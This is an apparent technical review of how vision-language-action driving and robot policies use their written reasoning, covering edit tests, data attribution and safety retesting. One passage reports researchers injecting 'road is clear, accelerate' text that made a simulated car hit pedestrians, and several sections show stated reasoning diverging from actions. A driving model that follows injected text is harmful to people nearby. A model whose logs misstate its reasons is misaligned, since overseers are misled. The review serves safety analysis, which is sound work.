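### Motion through the statement or alongside it

A network can produce a statement from the image and then compute the motion from that statement. It can also compute the motion directly from the image and produce the statement alongside it. In either case, it may output "slowing for the pedestrian" and slow down.

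Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give a strict definition of the first case. For a single statement $z$, an input $o$ and a motion $a$, it amounts to

$$p(a \mid do(z = z'),\, o) = p(a \mid z')$$

The notation $do(z = z')$ means that an experimenter overwrites the statement with $z'$. The input no longer appears on the right-hand side, so once the statement is fixed, the picture must have no further effect. An arm that follows short written subtasks can't meet this condition, because it needs the picture to find the plate. A weaker condition is enough for locating a failure. If the experimenter changes the statement's value for some quantity, such as the target object or the rim's distance, that quantity should change to match in the motion.

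To test this, an engineer edits the statement, keeps the image, instruction, joint angles and random starting numbers the same, and generates the motion again. Suppose a policy writes "rim at 56 cm", which is correct, but closes the gripper at 50 cm. The engineer changes the text to "rim at 60 cm". If the gripper still closes at 50 cm, the motion probably doesn't depend on the written distance, so the correct number in the log isn't evidence of the estimate behind the motion. If the gripper closes at 54 cm, the policy uses the written number, and the six-centimeter error arises after the policy writes it.

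*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee et al., 2026) shows such an edit for Alpamayo 1.5. The model was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow, but it wrote that the light for traffic going straight was green and drove on. When the researchers replaced this text with a version that identified the arrow and called for a stop, the predicted trajectory slowed toward a stop. Its average distance from the human driver's trajectory, taking the best of six samples, fell from 8.83 to 2.02 meters.

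Checking whether statements and motions agree is easier, but it can't replace the edit. Foutter and colleagues prove that agreement is necessary under their definition, but point out that it isn't sufficient, since a network can write statements that match its motions without using them to compute those motions. They also had an annotator compare 200 samples from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. The later model often predicted better trajectories even where its reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

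### Replaced reasoning in driving models

Nguyen and colleagues ran the edit test on both Alpamayo models and on ORION, another driving model, in the CARLA simulator. As a control, they put each model's own text back through the editing procedure, which changed nothing in any of 24 experiments.

ORION's text affects its motion, but apparently not through the meaning of the words. Its stated intention to speed up, hold speed or slow down was compatible with its action along 74% to 100% of the road, depending on the scenario and the distance to the obstacle. But the researchers also inserted a text that had accompanied braking into every step of a run on an empty road. This shortened the distance that ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds by 0.437 meters on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 meters, and the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened it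 by 0.846 meters.

Alpamayo 1.5 agreed with its own text less often. As it approached a stopped car, agreement fell to 13%, partly because the car had already slowed to a crawl while the text still called for slowing down. Yet it responded to the content of inserted text:

| Text inserted on an empty road | Change in distance planned for the next 2 s |
|---|---|
| The model's own text | 0.000 m |
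| Accelerate | +0.083 m |
| Brake for a pedestrian | −0.346 m |
| Brake for a car | −0.391 m |

With the text about a car, the vehicle covered 20.1 meters less in 5.9 seconds than it did without the text. Alpamayo R1's response was three to five times weaker in the single-step tests, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to its lack of the additional training.

This dependence can cause hazardous behavior. Nguyen and colleagues placed an obstacle on a simulated road and kept inserting the text "road is clear, accelerate". Without the inserted text, Alpamayo 1.5 always stopped. With it, the model hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four. The text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. Nvidia trained these models on real video, so they may recognize objects less reliably in simulated images, and the researchers treat the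 measured effects as upper bounds.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result for Alpamayo 1.5. They inserted explanations that called for incompatible maneuvers, and the predicted trajectory stayed the same even when they masked parts of the input. They tried this on only one scene, taken from real driving data. Both results can be right, because the pedestrian trials suggest that the text matters less when the picture gives a strong signal. An engineer therefore can't establish once for a whole model whether the trajectory depends on the text, and has to repeat the edit in the scene of the failed run.

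Chembu and colleagues also compared 13 models and found a correlation of only −0.1 between accuracy on questions about causes in a scene and trajectory error. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.6 to 0.5. Even a precise estimate would not show whether any one model uses its own reasoning.

### Replaced reasoning in a manipulation policy

DeepThinkVLA, a policy for robot arms, writes a trace before every chunk of ten commands. Its developers also used reinforcement learning to strengthen the link between reasoning and action. Karnik and colleagues replaced the trace throughout 100 simulated rollouts:

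| Trace given to the policy | Rollouts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Own trace with "holding" and "not holding" swapped | 87% |
| Own trace with the wrong object | 87% |
| Own trace with false positions | 88% |
| Own trace with the opposite action, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the differences from the policy's own trace is statistically significant, though the experiment could have missed effects of up to about ten points. Still, a policy that followed its text should have done badly when told to release an object it was about to grasp. The edits did disturb the motion, but reversing the action changed the gripper command in 18.8% of the edited chunks, about as often as deleting the trace (18.6%) and less often than replacing it with gibberish (22.2%).

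*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, an earlier study of the same policy, found that the policy's actions were sensitive to which object the trace named. That study corrupted the traces adversarially and used the standard LIBERO tasks, which may explain the difference.

Karnik and colleagues also compared the policy's traces with its finger movements. When a trace described an upcoming grasp or release, the fingers made the matching movement in the next chunk 9.0% of the time, made the opposite movement 14.9% of the time, and otherwise moved by no more than two millimeters. Many of the cases without movement may be harmless, since an arm still approaching a bowl does not need to close its gripper yet, but the opposite movements are harder to justify. After traces that described an upcoming release, the gripper closed in 23.7% of chunks and opened in 8.7%.

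TRUST, a method for improving the reasoning itself, trains a second model to estimate, word by word, whether a reasoning trace will turn out correct, and steers the choice of the next word when the estimate is low. The share of correct statements about whether the gripper held something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%. But over 1,509 rollouts, the success rate went from 78.9% to 78.3%, with 68 failures turning into successes and 77 successes into failures. In this case, a manufacturer who corrected false statements in the log would not have made the robot succeed more often.

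### Correct names and failed actions

*VLAN* crosses its separate scores for naming the obstacle and for acting. General-purpose vision-language models receive a few pictures of a route and predict the next movements of a drone or a four-legged robot. An action succeeds if the movements reach the goal without a collision. The last two columns are calculated from the other four:

| Model | Named, succeeded | Named, failed | Misnamed, succeeded | Misnamed, failed | Success if named | Success if misnamed |
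|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 4.8% | 23.3% | 8.5% | 63.4% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.3% | 12.8% | 39.7% | 30.1% | 57% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.9% | 16.4% | 33.2% | 21.4% | 64% | 61% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 26.5% | 12.3% | 37.6% | 23.6% | 68% | 61% |
| Idefics3-8B | 14.9% | 10.4% | 40.4% | 34.2% | 59% | 54% |
| Molmo2-8B | 4.8% | 9.7% | 24.1% | 61.4% | 33% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 4.5% | 16.7% | 20.1% | 58.7% | 21% | 26% |

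On 23.3% of trajectories, Qwen2.5-VL-3B named the obstacle correctly but still failed. The researchers call this "pure planning failure" in a table caption, but they caution in the text that it doesn't isolate action generation. A model can name a tree branch correctly but misjudge where it is, or fail to account for which robot it is guiding.

The last two columns give another reason for caution. Each model's success rate differed by at most seven points depending on whether it named the obstacle correctly, and Llama-3.2 succeeded less often when it did. If naming and acting are almost unrelated, some correct names will coincide with failed actions by chance. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has so many of these cases mainly because it fails on 87% of all trajectories.

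Edits to a model's internal state can show a similar separation. *CARD* (Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling, 2026) tested four vision-language models on pictures of a grid in which agents hold gates open for one another. It asked the models whether an agent had seen its partner cross and what the agent should do next. Linear probes could read the answer to the first question from the models' activations with 78% to 94% accuracy. Adding the probe's direction to Gemma-4's activations shifted its results by 33.3 points on the first question and 4.9 points on the second. For Qwen2-VL, the shifts were 15.3 and 0.0 points.

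The researchers conclude that information about what the agent saw doesn't affect its choice of action. However, the models gave nearly the same answer about what to do, such as "don't release", in every scene. They may never have worked out what the agent should do with that information, in which case there was no choice for the information to affect. None of these models was trained to control a robot, so the study is more useful to robot developers for its test design than for its finding.

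### An intent state inside the action expert

An intermediate output can be a vector instead of text. In *Act with Intent*, Lee, Mo and Han (2026) train the action expert to form a vector that represents what the next movement should achieve. During training, a separate vision-language model processes a video of a demonstrated segment and interprets the segment's purpose. The policy learns to reproduce that model's internal representation halfway through the action expert, using only the inputs it will have at run time.

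The training also pushes the motion to depend on this state. In half of the updates, Lee and colleagues block the direct path from the backbone to the positions that generate the motion, so information about the scene has to pass through the intent state. In those updates, they also add a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mis}} = \max(0,\; m + D_{\text{right}} - D_{\text{swap}})$$

$D_{\text{right}}$ is the prediction error with the correct intent state, and $D_{\text{swap}}$ is the error with the intent state from another example. The penalty is zero only if swapping the state increases the error by at least the margin $m$. The training objective therefore includes the edit test.

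To test whether the finished policy used the state, they ran GR00T N1.7 on four simulated tasks while editing the part of the state that differs between tasks. The policy succeeded 84.5% of the time when that part was replaced with content for the same task, 45.2% with content for a different task, and 1.0% with random noise. Forcing the part that tracks progress to an early stage reduced success to 7.3%, and forcing it to a late stage reduced it to 5.5%. The arm then made errors such as trying to put down an object with an empty gripper, as one would expect if the policy treated the grasp as complete.

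These results show an internal state that engineers can locate and edit, and that the motion partly depends on. When the state held the wrong task's content, the arm still completed the original task almost half the time, probably because the direct path from the backbone is open again at run time. The edits also changed two accompanying representations, one for the expected picture and one for the purpose in words, so the effects can't be attributed to the intent state alone. Because the state is a set of vectors, an engineer who wants to read it after a failure needs a probe, with all the controls that probes require.

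### The case for and against a built-in interface

Intermediate outputs don't have to make a policy worse. Lee and colleagues' method raised GR00T N1.7's success rate from 64.3% to 84.7% on the simulated tasks and from 62.0% to 68.7% on a real robot. It added about five milliseconds to each 56-millisecond computation. A version with unsupervised vectors in the same place did worse than the original model, so extra capacity doesn't explain the gain. Foutter and colleagues rewarded a driving policy for keeping picture, text and trajectory consistent. They report that it responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading policy to pictures edited to show rare situations, and that its ordinary driving remained competitive.

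Where the motion follows the text, correcting the text can also prevent harm. TRUST raised the share of correct reasoning in Alpamayo 1.5 from 75.9% to 90.0%. In 300 difficult simulated clips, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Karnik and colleagues selected these clips because the uncorrected model strayed more than 30 meters from the human driver's route in them, so some improvement on a second run could be luck. But choosing the best of four complete traces left the rate in the same clips at 15.3%, so luck is probably not the whole explanation. Over all 888 clips, the rate fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which is not statistically significant. These rates correspond to about 14 fewer collisions in the difficult clips and about six more collisions in the others.

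Checking the written trace with TRUST increased Alpamayo 1.5's computation time by about 81%, to roughly 2.3 seconds per step on a data-center processor. A car at 50 km/h travels about 32 meters in that time.

Training for driving may also make the text less reliable. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% of Chembu and colleagues' questions correctly, compared with 70.6% for the general model with the same backbone. They found the largest losses where training rewarded reasoning together with the trajectory, although they compared only four such pairs of models. Nguyen and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off. Errors in the text affect the driving if the motion follows the text closely, but the text can't explain the motion if it doesn't.

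False assurance seems the more serious risk for a SOTIF analysis, because people may stop looking for problems after reading a fluent log. An analyst who selected a driving model by how well its words matched its actions would have chosen ORION, whose braking depended on its text about as much when the words were shuffled. A manufacturer could guard against this by accepting the log as evidence only if the model passes the edit test, and by repeating the test in the scenes that matter for safety. Without a passed test, analysts can use the statements at most as hints about where to look.

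Predicted paths and boxes are better than sentences for locating an error, because an engineer can measure how far they deviate from the scene and edit them by a known amount. With a policy like MolmoAct, the engineer could shift the end of the path from the rim of a bowl to a point beside it. If the gripper follows the edited path, then a path that ended short of the rim in a failed run would indicate an error in the steps leading up to the path. If the path ended on the rim, the error would be in the later steps or in the arm. But the path doesn't specify when the gripper closes, so a grasp that came too early would still not show up in any output between the image and the command.

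## Retraining and repair as tests of a diagnosis

A diagnosis also predicts what will fix the failure. If an arm misses a bowl because the policy misjudges the rim's position, training that improves this estimate should stop the misses and leave other behavior unchanged. Developers retrain their policies anyway, so such a test may take little extra work. But most retraining changes so much at once that several diagnoses predict the same success.

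When the camera is turned and the rim is at 56 centimeters, the policy closes its gripper at 50. Either its estimate of the rim's position falls back to 50, or the estimate is right and the action expert doesn't use it. If an engineer retrains the whole network on 200 demonstrations with the camera turned and the misses stop, that result fits both diagnoses, because the training could change every weight and rewarded only the right movement. If the rim was at 56 in all 200 demonstrations, the network may have learned to reach for 56 whenever the view looks turned. It would then miss a rim at 53, and the original fault would still be there.

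Narrower repairs can distinguish the two diagnoses:

| Retraining | If the estimate is wrong | If the estimate is right but unused |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, on demonstrations with the camera turned | Catch | Catch |
| Backbone only, on questions about the rim's distance | Catch | Miss |
| Action expert only, on demonstrations with the camera turned | Miss, unless it finds the distance elsewhere | Catch |

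Even the backbone repair needs a control, such as the same amount of training on the same pictures but with questions about the bowl's color. If the control helps just as much, the repair probably worked by making the view familiar. A failed repair is weaker evidence, because the engineer may have used too few pictures, or the backbone may have learned to answer in words without changing what the action expert reads.

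### Scenes that give away the instruction

*LangForce* traces poor instruction following to the training data. On the paper's 24 household tasks from the RoboCasa simulator, a policy trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time and one trained with them 47.8%, a gap that could be due to chance at 50 rollouts per task. On LIBERO's Goal suite, whose tasks share a scene, the same comparison gave 9.8% and 97.4%.

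The argument rests on a bound from information theory:

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

$H(\ell \mid v)$ is the uncertainty about the instruction $\ell$ once the picture $v$ is known. $I(\ell; a \mid v)$ measures how closely the action $a$ is tied to the instruction once the picture is known. If every training scene comes with only one instruction, both are zero, and the data can't teach the policy when to act differently on different instructions. This locates an insufficiency in the data, but it doesn't show that a policy trained with instructions ignores them, because a network can use information it doesn't need.

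The remedy adds 64 positions between the backbone and the action expert, which reads only those positions. During training, the model processes them once without access to the instruction and once with it. An extra term in the training objective rewards the model if these positions make the instruction easier to predict than the picture alone does. Success on SimplerEnv, another simulated benchmark, rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. Adding the positions without the extra term gave 57.5%. On a real arm that had to pick out vegetables, successes rose from 71 to 97 of 120.

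If the remedy works by restoring the use of language, its gains should come where the ordinary policy neglects an instruction it needs. The RoboCasa results don't show this clearly:

| RoboCasa tasks | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions | *LangForce* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into a cabinet, drawer or microwave, then close it | 54.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% |
| From a cutting board | 45.2% | 52.8% | 53.2% |
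| From a placemat | 32.5% | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| From a tray | 44.8% | 39.2% | 47.2% |
| From a plate | 42.0% | 58.5% | 58.5% |

The remedy added nothing in the plate tasks, where instructions mattered most, perhaps because the ordinary policy already used the instructions. It added eight points in the tray tasks, where the policy trained without instructions had done better than the ordinary one. Some of these differences are noise, since each group has only 200 to 300 rollouts per policy, but part of the gain may have nothing to do with language.

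The researchers also measured each model's error in predicting the Goal suite's instructions from the picture. The error was 9.47 nats per token for the repaired model and 8.51 for the ordinary one. They interpret the repaired model's larger error as uncertainty that the ordinary model had lost. But ten equally likely instructions leave only $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats of uncertainty for a whole sentence. Most of both errors must therefore come from bad prediction, and bad prediction doesn't confirm the diagnosis.

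### Pretraining the action expert

In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose another cause for the same failure. They argue that the action expert, which usually starts from random weights, learns to act from the picture alone, and that its training signals then damage the backbone. Their method first trains the action expert without instructions, with the backbone frozen. It then inserts new layers between the trained ones, adds the instructions, and trains the whole action expert. Learned gates set how much each backbone layer contributes.

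They compared versions of the method on simulated pick-and-place tasks. "Protected" means that the action expert's training signals don't reach the backbone:

| Training | Seen objects | Unseen objects | Unseen containers | Unseen objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, backbone trained too | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| One stage, backbone protected | 90% | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| Two stages, backbone protected | 96% | 74% | 90% | 62% |
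| Two stages, backbone trained too | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |

If damage to the backbone were the main cause, protecting it should have been enough. But protection alone barely helped with unseen objects and made performance worse with unseen containers, while the two-stage training helped with or without protection. The comparison therefore counts against backbone damage as the main cause, which a single successful repair couldn't do.

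The evidence that the action expert's starting weights are at fault is less complete. With all its layers pretrained and no new ones inserted, success with unseen objects was 56%, no better than without pretraining. Success was 70% with unseen containers and 44% with unseen objects and surroundings. The gain seems to depend on both the pretraining and the added layers.

They also sorted the remaining failures on a real robot. One instruction was to store items in a box and then put an object on a plate. Both pi-0.5 and the APT policy succeeded at each task alone at least 80% of the time.

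| Outcome of 20 trials | pi-0.5 | APT |
|---|---|---|
| Both tasks completed | 0 | 13 |
| Wrong task, or a switch at the wrong time | 12 | 2 |
| Right task, wrong target | 8 | 4 |
| Physical execution failed | 0 | 1 |

The two policies did about equally well when the instructions came one at a time, so pi-0.5 struggled with the combined instruction, not the movements. But the comparison is between two models with different backbones and training data, not one model before and after a repair, so the table can't show that pretraining removed the language failures. The labels also come from watching the robot. For example, in another task, pi-0.5 kept pushing clutter aside after the target was exposed. In one passage, Xu, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to weak recognition of the target, and in another to a failure to move on to the next step.

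A repair aimed at language should also leave visual skills intact. On LIBERO-PRO, *LangForce* succeeded in 10% to 48% of rollouts where the instruction named a different object, while pi-0.5 never exceeded 1%. But when the objects were swapped and the instruction stayed the same, *LangForce* did worse than pi-0.5, for example 4% against 38% in the Goal scenes. The researchers suspect that enforcing the link to language suppressed visual cues. Checking this would require running the same test on the policy that *LangForce* started from, which isn't pi-0.5.

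### Lock-in after post-training

Retraining can also cause the failure. In *Breaking Lock-In*, Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained the pretrained pi-0.5 further on 80 or 100 demonstrations of a single task, such as putting the right-hand cup in a box. When they kept the scene the same but asked for the left-hand cup, the policy produced by ordinary fine-tuning still went for the right-hand one. They call this *lock-in* and distinguish fixation on trained objects from fixation on trained places.

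Their diagnosis has two parts. Fine-tuning shifts the visual encoder, the part that turns image patches into vectors, so the network connects words to objects less well. It also biases motion generation toward the trained target. To limit the shift, they add a penalty to the usual imitation error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda \, \|\theta_v - \theta_v^{\text{pre}}\|^2$$

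Here $\theta_v$ are the encoder's weights and $\theta_v^{\text{pre}}$ their values before fine-tuning. Against the bias, they compute each refinement of the movement twice, with the trained instruction ($u_{\text{old}}$) and with the new one ($u_{\text{new}}$), and exaggerate the difference by choosing a large enough $w$:

$$u = u_{\text{old}} + w\,(u_{\text{new}} - u_{\text{old}})$$

This *guidance* changes no weights. The table adds up the successes on tasks of the same kind:

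| Version | New object, 60 trials | New place, 60 trials | Door with a new label, 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty and guidance | 55 | 38 | 13 |
| Penalty only | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Guidance only | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen encoder and guidance | 43 | 21 | 4 |

The penalty was nearly enough for new objects. For new places, neither repair worked alone, so the insufficiency has to be located in both the encoder and the motion generation, as with the bowl failures that needed two corrections.

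Freezing the encoder prevents any shift, but it did worse than the penalty and guidance. When the researchers moved the object in a stove task without changing the instruction, the policy with the frozen encoder succeeded in 7 of 20 trials, compared with 16 for the penalty and guidance. This complicates the diagnosis, because freezing should work best if every shift does harm. Some changes to the encoder must be useful, and the experiment doesn't identify the harmful ones.

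The success with new places has another possible explanation, because each of those scenes had only one alternative to the trained target. Guidance pushes the movement away from the trained instruction, so the arm might reach the left cup without the policy connecting the word "left" to a location. A scene with three cups would test this.

### Tracing a failure to demonstrations

Data attribution looks for the demonstrations behind a policy's behavior. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate how the policy's expected result $J$ would change if a demonstration $\xi$ counted for more in training. A successful rollout scores 1 and a failed one −1. The *influence* of the demonstration is

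$$\Psi(\xi) = -\nabla_\theta J^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \ell(\xi)$$

where $\ell(\xi)$ is the policy's imitation error on the demonstration. Its gradient shows how the demonstration pulls on the weights $\theta$. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the total training error, which determines how far the weights give way to that pull. The gradient of $J$ converts the movement of the weights into a change in the expected result. Removing one of $n$ demonstrations changes $J$ by about $-\Psi/n$.

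Suppose a policy consists of a single number, the closing point, and learns the average of four demonstrations at 50, 50, 50 and 56 centimeters, so it closes at 51.5. The rim is at 56, and for simplicity $J$ is minus the squared miss, or −20.25. With a training error of half the squared distance, $H$ is 1, and a demonstration at 50 has an influence of $-9 \times 1.5 = -13.5$. The formula predicts that removing it improves $J$ by about 3.4. Retraining without it moves the closing point to 52 and improves $J$ by 4.25. The formula gets the sign right but underestimates the improvement, and the approximation is rougher in a deep network.

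Nobody can compute the gradient of $J$ directly on a real robot, because $J$ depends on physics. Agia and colleagues show that the influence equals an average over rollouts $\tau$:

$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{T} \sum_{(s',a') \in \tau} \; \sum_{(s,a) \in \xi} \Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

$R(\tau)$ is the rollout's score and $T$ is its length. $\Psi_a$ estimates how much more likely a training step $(s,a)$ made the policy to choose action $a'$ in situation $s'$. Demonstrations that made the actions in failed rollouts more likely therefore get negative scores.

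*CUPID* includes a test on a real arm whose failures had a known cause. The arm had to pull a book off a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. Horizontal pulls were more common in demonstrations with a white background, and against that background the policy often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, which then fell. *CUPID*'s method ranked the horizontal pulls with a white background as harmful, and filtering the data raised success from 44% to 84%. A competing method that compares failed and successful runs attributed the failures to the stacked book. Here the repair supports the diagnosis well, though the diagnosis locates a pattern in the data rather than a part of the network.

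Another of their tasks shows that a repair can leave the insufficiency in place. The arm had learned to slide a bin under a shelf, and the researchers secretly shifted the bin's weight so that sliding failed every time. After they filtered the data, the policy lifted the bin more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. It still couldn't detect the shifted weight, but its new strategy no longer depended on doing so. The repair is a good safety measure, but it provides little evidence about where the network had gone wrong. The filtered data from this task and a rope task also improved pi-0, a different network, as one would expect if the problem lay in the demonstrations.

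Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025), in *DataMIL*, instead predict a policy's performance by adding up a score for each training example in the selected data:

$$\hat f(D') = \sum_{z_i \in D'} \tau(z_i)$$

One way to find the scores $\tau$ is to train many policies on random subsets of the data and fit the scores to the results. To avoid running each policy on a robot, Dass and colleagues measured its imitation error on a few held-out demonstrations. On one simulated task, training on the best-scoring 10% of the data gave seven times the success rate of training on all of it. They also selected data for real robots from a large public collection. But held-out demonstrations are successes, so these scores can't explain a particular failure.

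*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scaled influence estimates to pi-0 and 50 jointly trained tasks, cutting the computation from about 8,055 to 26 GPU-hours. On six real two-armed tasks, a policy trained on the best-ranked two thirds of the demonstrations succeeded in 68.0% of 150 trials, compared with 60.0% for training on all of them and 50.0% for training on a random two thirds. A repair needs a control like the random subset, which shows that the choice of demonstrations mattered. The eight-point gain over the full data is within the margin of error.

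### Choosing a measure under Clause 8

ISO 21448's measures call for different amounts of evidence:

| What the evidence supports | Measure it would justify |
|---|---|
| A trigger, such as a turned camera, with no known place in the network | Forbid operation under that condition |
| Training scenes that give away the instruction | Record several tasks in each scene, and until then allow only instructions tested in that scene |
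| Lock-in after fine-tuning | Limit changes to the encoder and correct the motion bias, or accept only trained instructions |
| A group of demonstrations that drives the failure | Remove or rebalance them and retrain |
| A reliable alarm early enough for a person to react | Hand over to a person |

*LangForce* also recommends recording ambiguous scenes as the more fundamental solution. Restricting the instructions doesn't require access to the activations, because ordinary software can compare each request with a list and ask a person about any request that isn't on it. None of these measures requires identifying a layer, which is necessary only if a manufacturer wants to retrain or edit one part of the policy and keep the rest.

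### Retesting when every weight may have moved

After an engineer replaces the planner in a modular robot, the old test results for the camera software largely still hold if its code and inputs haven't changed. Retraining a VLA leaves no part whose old test results can be relied on in this way. Even if training changes only the action expert, every task uses its weights, so a repair for black bowls can alter how the arm handles knives.

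The retest should start with the failed scenes, run from the same starting states, and add new scenes that have the same trigger but weren't used in retraining. For the bowl, that means testing rims at 53 and 59 centimeters as well as 56. The retest can check instructions as Huang and colleagues do, by keeping the scene fixed and changing only the object or place named. A manufacturer who fine-tunes on 100 demonstrations of one corrected grasp risks the same lock-in, and repeating the trained instruction wouldn't reveal it.

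Checking that previously safe behavior is still safe takes more runs than checking that the original failure is repaired. If retraining made 1% of previously safe runs hazardous, 100 reruns would miss this with a probability of $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$. With 300 reruns, the probability falls to about 5%. The engineer should count new failures and new successes separately, since the overall success rate doesn't change when the two are equal in number. The engineer should also compare forces, speeds and distances from people before and after retraining.

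To confirm the diagnosis as well as the repair, the engineer has to measure the diagnosed quantity again. If the estimate was wrong, a probe that read 50 for the rim at 56 should now read 56, and overwriting that value should move the gripper. If the arm catches the rim while the estimate still reads 50, the retraining changed the behavior in some other way. The old probe may no longer fit the new activations, so the engineer has to fit a new one and repeat its controls. Named features and any alarms that read them also have to be refitted and rechecked, including any alarm the manufacturer relies on to hand over control.
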